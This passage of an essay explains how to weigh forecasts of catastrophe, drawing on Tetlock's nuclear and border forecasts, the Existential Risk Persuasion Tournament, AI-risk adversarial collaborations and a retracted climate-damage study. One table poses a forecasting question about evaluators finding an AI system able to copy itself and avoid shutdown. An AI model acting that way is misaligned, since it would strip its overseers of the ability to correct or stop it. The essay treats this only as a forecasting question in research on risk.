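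The forecasts that avoid most of these faults look only a short way ahead. In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within one to six months. About a year before closing, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at judging whether an event was more likely to happen than not. Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, still did much better than chance. That is encouraging for questions about next year, but warnings about distant catastrophes look decades ahead.

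### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that came due in 2022

Tetlock had some older forecasts, collected as a sideline to a larger study of expert judgement. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. They gave separate probabilities for the next five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 questions about borders, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada or Russia's border with Ukraine would move.

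Tetlock and colleagues picked topics where change is slow and fairly rare, to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate at a range that sceptics such as the writer Nassim Taleb had called hopeless. They counted anyone who had worked on a subject as a specialist in it. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with nine specialists on borders. The other forecasters were highly educated generalists.

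India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The average 25-year forecasts, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give in a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), included these:

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
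| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Specialists gave higher probabilities to the countries that tested and mostly lower ones to those that didn't. Of their forecasts above 50%, 23% failed (15 of 66), compared with 45% for the others (37 of 83). They also missed fewer real cases. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. In the three-part split of that score, the advantage came mainly from higher resolution (0.046 against 0.023), since calibration error was almost the same (0.002 and 0.003).

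The researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied, because a frightening subject helps a career. Over 25 years both groups overstated the spread of nuclear weapons, the specialists by an average of 4 percentage points and the other group by 6. Readers therefore can't assume that people who work on a danger are the most likely to exaggerate it.

Specialists were no better overall than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Of the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 24% did not come true, compared with 27% for non-specialists, but the specialists' average Brier score was slightly worse. Both groups underestimated the likelihood of change. Their 25-year forecasts were 3 or 4 percentage points too low on average, and about a tenth of the changes they had put below 50% happened.

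Border forecasts also lost more accuracy than nuclear forecasts as the time horizon grew. One measure of accuracy is how often a group gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to a case where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Nuclear specialists scored about 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, scores fell from about 86% to 75%.

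The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to go through known technical steps, and its reasons for wanting one are fairly well understood, whereas borders move for reasons that differ from place to place. If Treisman is right, someone judging a warning should ask how well anyone understands the process that would lead to the catastrophe before considering how eminent the speaker is.

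These results rest on very few events. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the same specialists answered about each of them up to three times, so their 66 confident forecasts are not 66 separate tests. Tetlock and colleagues concede that with enough comparisons between specialists and generalists, the specialists will sometimes win by luck. They also checked how near misses could have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have grown a little if Iran had tested a weapon. It would have shrunk if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, though in the original calculations they would still have led.

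### What the 1997 group expected of nuclear war

The 34 people questioned in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists got better scores, but not by enough to prove much. On average, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave that outcome a probability of 0.89, and the other group's gave it 0.82. If each average is treated as one person's forecast, the outcome favours the specialists by only about 1.09 to 1. The difference between the groups at 25 years was also small enough to be chance. The record can't show which group was better at forecasting longer periods, because they gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years.

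The specialists' estimates are more consistent with each other. An 11% risk repeated every 25 years would reach 37% in a century, close to their 40%. The others' 18% would reach 55%, well above the 42% they gave. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may not have realised how fast a repeated risk adds up. Across the questions on nuclear weapons and borders, most people who gave a probability of at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply.

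People who thought nuclear deterrence robust also scored better than people who thought it fragile. They had given lower probabilities of war, and when no war comes, any proper scoring rule gives lower probabilities a better score. Their better scores are therefore not evidence that deterrence is robust. If war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, by 0.85 to 0.73 on the Brier rule and 3.21 to 2.63 on the logarithmic rule.

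Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude, their forecasters had to hurry, and their questions were easy ones about a calm period of history. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The researchers treated each zero as 1% when they calculated the log scores, to avoid infinite penalties. This was sensible, but it meant that log scoring, the rule best suited to rare disasters, could no longer distinguish "one in a hundred" from "impossible".

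They also admit nobody knows what the real risk of nuclear war was. It could have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use is still about 28% (0.95²⁵).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, put near and distant questions to the same people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams, revising their forecasts as they went.

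A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median estimates for all causes, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives those for AI.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
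| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

For each danger, "experts" means the people who specialised in it. The institute reported that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratios were similar, with the experts' probability of extinction about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. So the experts were not unusually alarmed about AI alone. People who gave one danger a high probability also tended to give the others high probabilities.

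Historical base rates don't settle the matter. Steinhardt's list of past disasters suggested that the chance of something killing a tenth of humanity is 0.1 to 0.2% a year, or 7.5% to 14.5% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 9% is within that range, but the experts' 20% is above it. To justify the higher figure, the experts need an argument that the future will be more dangerous than the past, and many thought they had one.

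Waiting won't settle it either. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by 0.91 ÷ 0.80, or 1.14 to 1. If there is one, it will favour the experts by 2.2 to 1. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post about the tournament's data, five participants, all superforecasters, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. If they were wrong, the log score would give them an infinite penalty, but extinction would leave nobody to calculate it.

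### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later years it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and the closest predictions score highest. The idea is that careful people's forecasts will converge on the truth, so trying to predict those forecasts leads participants towards it.

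Participants who scored well on this measure gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole. If people who are better at predicting others' opinions also tend to be better at forecasting distant events, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

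Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scoring picks out people who are accurate at short range, but it is unclear whether it does so for distant events. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they predicted other superforecasters' forecasts well, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. A shared mistake would also raise everyone's reciprocal score, so the method can't detect the error people worry about most in a consensus.

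The numbers may depend on who took part and how the questions were asked. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that in a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on practised forecasters, but even a much smaller effect could still matter.

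Months of argument changed few minds, even though the institute paid people to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had calmly weighed the evidence. They suspect that people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

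Several participants blamed the lack of agreement on the format, in which strangers exchanged written comments and might wait more than a week for a reply. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a forecast and forgetting the details before anyone answered. Stubbornness may therefore explain less of the disagreement than Karger and colleagues suggest. In 2023 the institute tried again, with 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 worried about it.

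### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

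The equal totals hide opposite mistakes in two fields, which the institute describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Nearly everyone underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
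| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. A similar contest that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 had already produced such a surprise. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress in that contest by the widest margin and continued to underestimate it in the second year, when AI researchers had begun to correct themselves.

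Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. So even within one tournament, there was no general rule that experts exaggerate or that superforecasters are too cautious.

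Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, similar to what Tetlock and colleagues found when they averaged the forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Even the median didn't beat the trend formula, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

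This is a poor result for the forecasters, but it doesn't make "no change" a good guide to catastrophes. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula that always predicts no change will score well on such questions, but it will fail to predict any catastrophe that does happen.

The correlations between accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the scores didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust, which the institute had hoped they would. With only 38 questions, a weak connection could have been missed by chance. But for now a reader can't defend the 1% estimate of extinction by citing superforecasters' better records, or the 6% estimate by citing experts' greater knowledge.

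Faster AI progress than expected should change the mind of someone who thinks extinction from AI unlikely because advanced AI seems far off. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI systems could cheaply replace human labour of every kind. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Underestimating the pace of AI can therefore explain only part of the gap, because the experts still thought extinction six times as likely when both groups assumed the same technology.

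The next questions can be scored in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability the superforecasters did, whereas if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability the experts did.

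## What can be checked before the date arrives

Someone could correctly predict whether Nick Bostrom will recognise artificial general intelligence by 2030 and still be wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with its first 38 answers, which did not show whose long-range estimates to trust. To judge a warning before 2100, people need to look for earlier events that depend on whether the warning is right, or examine how the forecaster reached the estimate.

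### Events that one side expects more than the other

An early indicator is an event that is likelier if the warning is right than if a rival view is right. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail within thirty years because water is washing soil out of its foundations. The dam's owner thinks the foundations are sound. They agree to watch for cloudy water below the dam over the next five years. The engineer's theory gives that a 60% chance, and the owner's gives it 20%, since mud can come from elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

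cloudy water: 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3
no cloudy water: 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5

Cloudy water triples the odds that the engineer is right, and five years of clear water halve them. Suppose a town councillor starts by giving the engineer a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. Cloudy water would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and five years of clear water would lower them to 0.5 to 9, or about 5%.

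The councillor's probability of seeing cloudy water is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%, which leaves 76% for clear water. The two possible later estimates, weighted by these probabilities, average exactly 10%, the councillor's present estimate. If a person's beliefs are consistent, this average always equals their present estimate. Anyone who expects to be more worried next year whatever happens should therefore already be more worried now, and a campaigner who would treat cloudy water as proof has to accept clear water as evidence against the warning.

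The test's reliability depends on the two percentages, so both sides should write them down beforehand. Otherwise the owner can claim afterwards that cloudy water was expected anyway. Three independent indicators, each with a ratio of 3, together multiply the odds by 27, but three cloudy samples from the same leak are much closer to one indicator. The best indicators are specific. For example, the pattern of ozone recovery by month and altitude was strong evidence because falling chlorine should produce it and ordinary changes in the weather should not.

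### Conditional trees

Finding a good indicator is often harder than doing the arithmetic. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get indicators from experts. An interviewer names the final outcome and asks for an earlier event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change the expert's estimate. The interviewer then asks the expert to suppose that this event has happened and name a later one, and so on. The answers form a tree in which each branch multiplies the probability of the outcome by some factor. In the paper's illustration, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5, so they are 1.75 times as likely to be infected as someone about whom nothing is known.

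The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned their answers into 75 precisely worded questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to these questions would change their minds. A question's "value of information" depends on how likely the event is and how far it would move the estimate. It ranges from 0%, for a question that makes no difference, to 100%, for one as informative as knowing the outcome. The councillor's cloudy water would score about 10%.

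The best question with an answer due by 2030 was whether AI systems will be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or similar parts of ordinary life. It scored 3.6%. The best of the popular AI questions that the researchers took from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

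That comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same eight people helped choose which of the 75 questions it included. The top question ranked first partly because of one person's strong opinion, and for every question, at least one participant would have learned little or nothing from the answer. No one knows yet whether people will change their minds as much as they said they would. The method is good for finding things to watch, but the scores are too uncertain to rank them finely.

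### Eight weeks of argument about AI

An indicator that would persuade one side may have no effect on the other. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to agree in advance on evidence that would shift their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were worried about AI, and the other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%.

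The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, before 2100. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions they disagreed on. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

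Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's new model that spring. Only one of the six cited something like a counter-argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

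The participants also estimated how various events by 2030 would change their minds. These are the median estimates of the risk if each event happens and if it doesn't:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% or 23% | 1% or 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% or 32% | 0.1% or 0.1% |
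| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% or 17% | 1% or 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages above 4% a year | 25% or 25% | 0.1% or 0.1% |

The first event was among those expected to narrow the disagreement most, yet for a typical pair of opponents the gap was expected to shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If it happened, the sceptics would become ten times as worried, but they gave it a 1% chance. The worried group gave it a 25% chance and would hardly change their estimate whether or not it happened. Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI, would not have changed the median person's estimate on either side.

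A sceptic who expects to change their estimate very little isn't necessarily being stubborn, and part of the explanation is arithmetic. If they put a risk at 0.1%, they can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%, because their possible later estimates have to average 0.1%.

Misunderstanding explains less of the disagreement. In a survey after the project, each side described the other's best arguments well. Both sides also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They differed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments that nobody had demonstrated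 in practice. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is right.

Rosenberg and colleagues published this work with a second study in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). According to the abstract, neither group changed its long-term estimates, but both recorded which events by 2030 would sway them. Academics who use the method with each other seem to change their views more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed 29 scholars who had finished such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually gather data and look at the result, whereas the AI groups have to wait.

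The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how divided experts are in general, and it isn't evidence for either side. Its value will come in 2030, when it will be hard for either side to claim to have expected the outcome all along.

### Do the figures fit together?

A speaker's probabilities can be checked against each other without any new evidence. The probability of a catastrophe within 25 years can't be lower than the probability within 10, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Other sets of figures are possible but need explaining. Suppose a speaker gives a catastrophe a 10% chance within 10 years, 12% within 25 and 15% within 100. If the risk stayed constant, 10% in a decade would grow to 23% in 25 years and 65% in a century. The speaker's figures imply that the risk is about 1% a year in the first decade and 0.15% a year in the following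 fifteen years, a sevenfold drop. This may be reasonable if, say, the world has to get through one dangerous decade, but the speaker should be able to explain why the risk would fall.

Tetlock and colleagues show how an inconsistent forecaster can score better than a consistent one. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 50% within five years, 60% within ten and 60% within 25. Compounding the 50% correctly would give 97% for 25 years. But if the 50% was far too high, 60% is closer to the truth than 97%.

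The parts of an argument should also multiply to the whole. If a disaster needs three steps, with chances of 50%, then 40% once the first has happened, then 30% once both have, that route has a probability of 6%. A speaker who puts the total at 20% owes an account of the other routes that supply the remaining 14 points. McCaslin and colleagues built a similar check into their survey:

P(disaster) must be at least P(event) × P(disaster if the event happens)

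A participant would have contradicted themselves by giving the disaster a 5% chance, an earlier event a 40% chance, and the disaster a 30% chance if that event happened, because the last two figures imply at least a 12% chance of disaster. The survey asked such people to revise their answers.

The check is useful even when it finds no contradiction. The sceptics in the AI study put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%. At a constant rate, that would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. The two figures can both hold, because the thousand-year question also counted halved populations and widespread misery, and the sceptics expected AI to overtake humans only centuries from now. But the comparison shows how much their low figure depends on that late date. Someone who accepted the rest of their reasoning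 but expected AI to overtake humans sooner would have to raise the estimate.

If a warning's figures contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong. Consistency is only weak evidence that they are right, because figures can agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Predicting other people's predictions

The institute's tournament rewarded long-range forecasts by reciprocal scoring, in which people predict what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) why this might encourage careful work. They imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. If they all write zero, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if everyone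 knows that one of them will always do the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

In reciprocal scoring, the researchers divide forecasters into two teams and reward each person for being close to the other team's median. They tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who expected no scoring. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can score those estimates against outcomes, because the same country can't both adopt a policy and do without it.

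The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics scores better by giving the optimistic answer. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article scores better by ignoring it, unless the other team is likely to have read it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams therefore miss fewer facts, but they don't correct mistakes that everyone shares. A good reciprocal score is fair evidence that a person worked carefully and knows the field's opinions, but only weak evidence that those opinions are true.

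People can also mistake a prediction of opinions for a prediction of events. The institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's forum post about the panel, its report first presented this figure as the probability of a rapid path, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

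### When the deadline moves

Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, so revisions alone don't make them less credible. They should announce each revision and give a reason that others can check. The estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 changed several times in a month, each time because of new observations. One of the worried participants in the AI study went from 60% to 30%, and gave as part of the reason that growing public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Others can check whether that concern lasted and ask for a new estimate if it didn't.

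It is a bad sign when a forecaster lets a deadline pass without comment and then gives a new one ten years later. This counts heavily only against a forecaster who sounded sure. If a forecaster gives a collapse a 5% chance every year, the average wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after each year without a collapse. The forecaster can therefore keep saying "about twenty years away" for two decades without contradiction.

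A warning can also become weaker while its date stays the same, if "collapse" becomes "disruption" or "will" becomes "could". A reader can find such changes in a few minutes by comparing the original wording with the latest version.

### Uzbekistan and the cost of climate change

Some errors are in the data and can't be found by reading the headline. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They compared weather and economic output in more than 1,600 regions and concluded that past emissions and the slow response of the climate had already committed the world to incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would be without climate change (likely range 11 to 29%). In PIK's press release, Levermann said that staying on the current path would "lead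 to catastrophic consequences".

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In one, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reran the analysis without one country, Uzbekistan, and the projected loss by 2100 on a very high emissions path fell from 62% to 23%. Errors in Uzbekistan's economic figures for 1995 to 1999 had distorted the global result.

In the other critique, Christof Schötz objected that the study treated neighbouring regions as too independent. A drought or a recession usually hits many provinces at once, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n regions all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

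n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty provinces with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. Ignoring this makes the range of uncertainty too narrow.

The three scientists corrected the Uzbek data, changed some of their statistical controls and allowed for the links between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) announced the new analysis and made it open to other researchers. The new mid-century estimate was 17%, with a range of 6 to 31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, as PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains. They planned to submit a new version for review.

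This is a fairly good revision record. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the authors had corrected some misprinted percentages in July 2024, and they told its reporter that they "broadly agree" with the critics. But they changed the method at the same time as the data, which makes it harder to tell why the central estimate fell by only two points. The critics' drop from 62% to 23% doesn't explain this, because it is for 2100 and comes only from leaving Uzbekistan out.

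Judged by the evidence available at the time, the 2024 paper unintentionally overstated how certain the damage by 2050 was and how severe it would be by 2100. The overstatement spread because a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the paper to update its climate scenarios, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts. An outsider could hardly have spotted the problem with the Uzbek figures, but could have noticed that the 62% estimate was far above most earlier ones and waited to see whether anyone could reproduce it.

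In a statement (PIK 2025), the authors maintained that climate change does substantial economic harm and that this harm outweighs the cost of ambitious action, and pointed out that the wider research agrees. That is a reason to consult the wider research, since a retracted paper adds no evidence to it. The retraction also doesn't show that the danger is small. The critics' recalculation still puts the loss of world income at 23% by 2100, though on an emissions path that researchers now consider implausible.

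## When a small probability justifies a loud warning

People who call a warning alarmist may mean that the stated probability is too high, or that the speaker is making too much fuss about a correct probability. Evidence for one complaint doesn't support the other. When asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth, an official who quoted that figure and demanded the evacuation of every city under its possible path would have been right about the odds. But the demand would have been excessive, because the possible impact was nearly eight years away and new observations were still coming in. An official who put the chance at 30% but asked only for more telescope time would have been alarmist about the odds, although the request was sensible.

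### The cost-loss rule

Whether a demand is proportionate depends on the probability of the loss, the cost of the precaution and how well the precaution works. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) illustrates a simple rule that weather forecasters use. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it guards against, it is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. This assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss, but many precautions prevent only part of it.

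Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution and e the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. The average cost is then

without the precaution: pL
with the precaution: C + p(1 − e)L

The second is smaller when

p > C/(eL)

Suppose a government can spend 1 billion on a precaution that would fully prevent a loss of 100 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. At 1%, a hundred such precautions cost 100 billion and prevent one loss of 100 billion on average, so the government breaks even. At 5%, 19 alarms in 20 are false, but twenty precautions cost 20 billion and save 100 billion on average. An official who refuses to act because the disaster "probably won't happen" is using a threshold of 50% instead of the correct 1%.

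Now suppose the same precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss. The threshold rises to 1 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 10%. Someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening should oppose this precaution and look for one that works better, even though they are as worried as before.

The rule can also show when a speaker's own figures are inconsistent. If a campaigner wants 20 billion for a precaution that would halve a loss of 100 billion, the spending is justified only if the probability of the loss is above 40%. A campaigner who believes it is 5% is asking for too much, even if the 5% is right.

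Warnings have drawbacks too, even when people only have to take shelter. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, which values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Psychologists call an alarm a hit when it precedes a real danger. Lowering the probability at which an alarm sounds brings more hits, but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, forecasters have to get better at telling real threats from false ones.

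*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives approximate figures for how false alarms increase as forecasters catch more real threats. To catch 50% of real threats, superforecasters would also have to raise the alarm over 16% of harmless ones. To catch 84%, they would have to raise it over 50% of harmless ones, and to catch 99%, over 90%. For ordinary forecasters, the corresponding false-alarm rates are 31%, 67% and 96%.

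The best choice depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose a government faces 1,000 possible disasters, ten of which will happen unless it acts. Each precaution costs 1 billion and works completely. With the superforecasters' figures, the total cost of precautions and missed disasters is:

| Real threats caught | False alarms | Total cost if a disaster costs 100 billion | Total cost if a disaster costs 1,000 billion |
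|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 158 | 663 billion | 5,163 billion |
| 84% | 495 | 663 billion | 2,103 billion |
| 99% | 891 | 911 billion | 1,001 billion |

Catching 99% of threats is a poor choice for the smaller disaster but easily the best of the three for the larger one, even though about 99% of the alarms are false. But it costs about as much as taking all 1,000 precautions without a forecast, so this kind of forecasting skill is worth almost nothing once the possible loss is large enough.

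The forecasters are probably worse at predicting rare events than their skill figures suggest, because those figures come from tournament questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of their training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

### Taleb against the forecasters

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis objected that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, which means that the rare extremes are large enough to dominate the average.

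In Steinhardt's count of past disasters, events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. At that rate, disasters that kill 10 million or 100 million people each add as much to the expected death toll as those that kill 1 million. Taleb and his co-authors think the pattern for pandemics is more extreme. If a pandemic ten times as deadly is only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in deaths adds twice as much to the expected toll as the one before. The average loss then depends mostly on pandemics worse than any on record, so nobody can put a reliable value for L into the cost-loss formula.

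For threats to survival that spread and multiply, Taleb and colleagues therefore want people to act without waiting for evidence of harm, and to relax only once there is "evidence of no harm." They compare this to doubting a pilot's skill, which is a reason to get off the plane while that is still possible. Waiting did little harm with the asteroid, because the danger did not grow while astronomers collected data. But if infections double every three days, a three-week wait multiplies them by 2⁷, or 128.

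They also called the superforecasting research a "masquerade", because tournament questions cover whether something will happen but not how bad it could get. Tetlock's group answered that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The American intelligence agency that paid for them wanted better answers to questions about the near future.

Taleb and his co-authors limit their demand to systemic risks, because "there are frivolous risk claims". Tetlock and colleagues' main counter-argument is that sorting the frivolous claims from the serious ones requires a judgement of probability, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without that judgement, anyone who can invent a worst-case story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The pilot example has the same weakness. Passengers rarely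 have proof that their pilot is competent, but they stay on board because they think an incompetent one is very unlikely.

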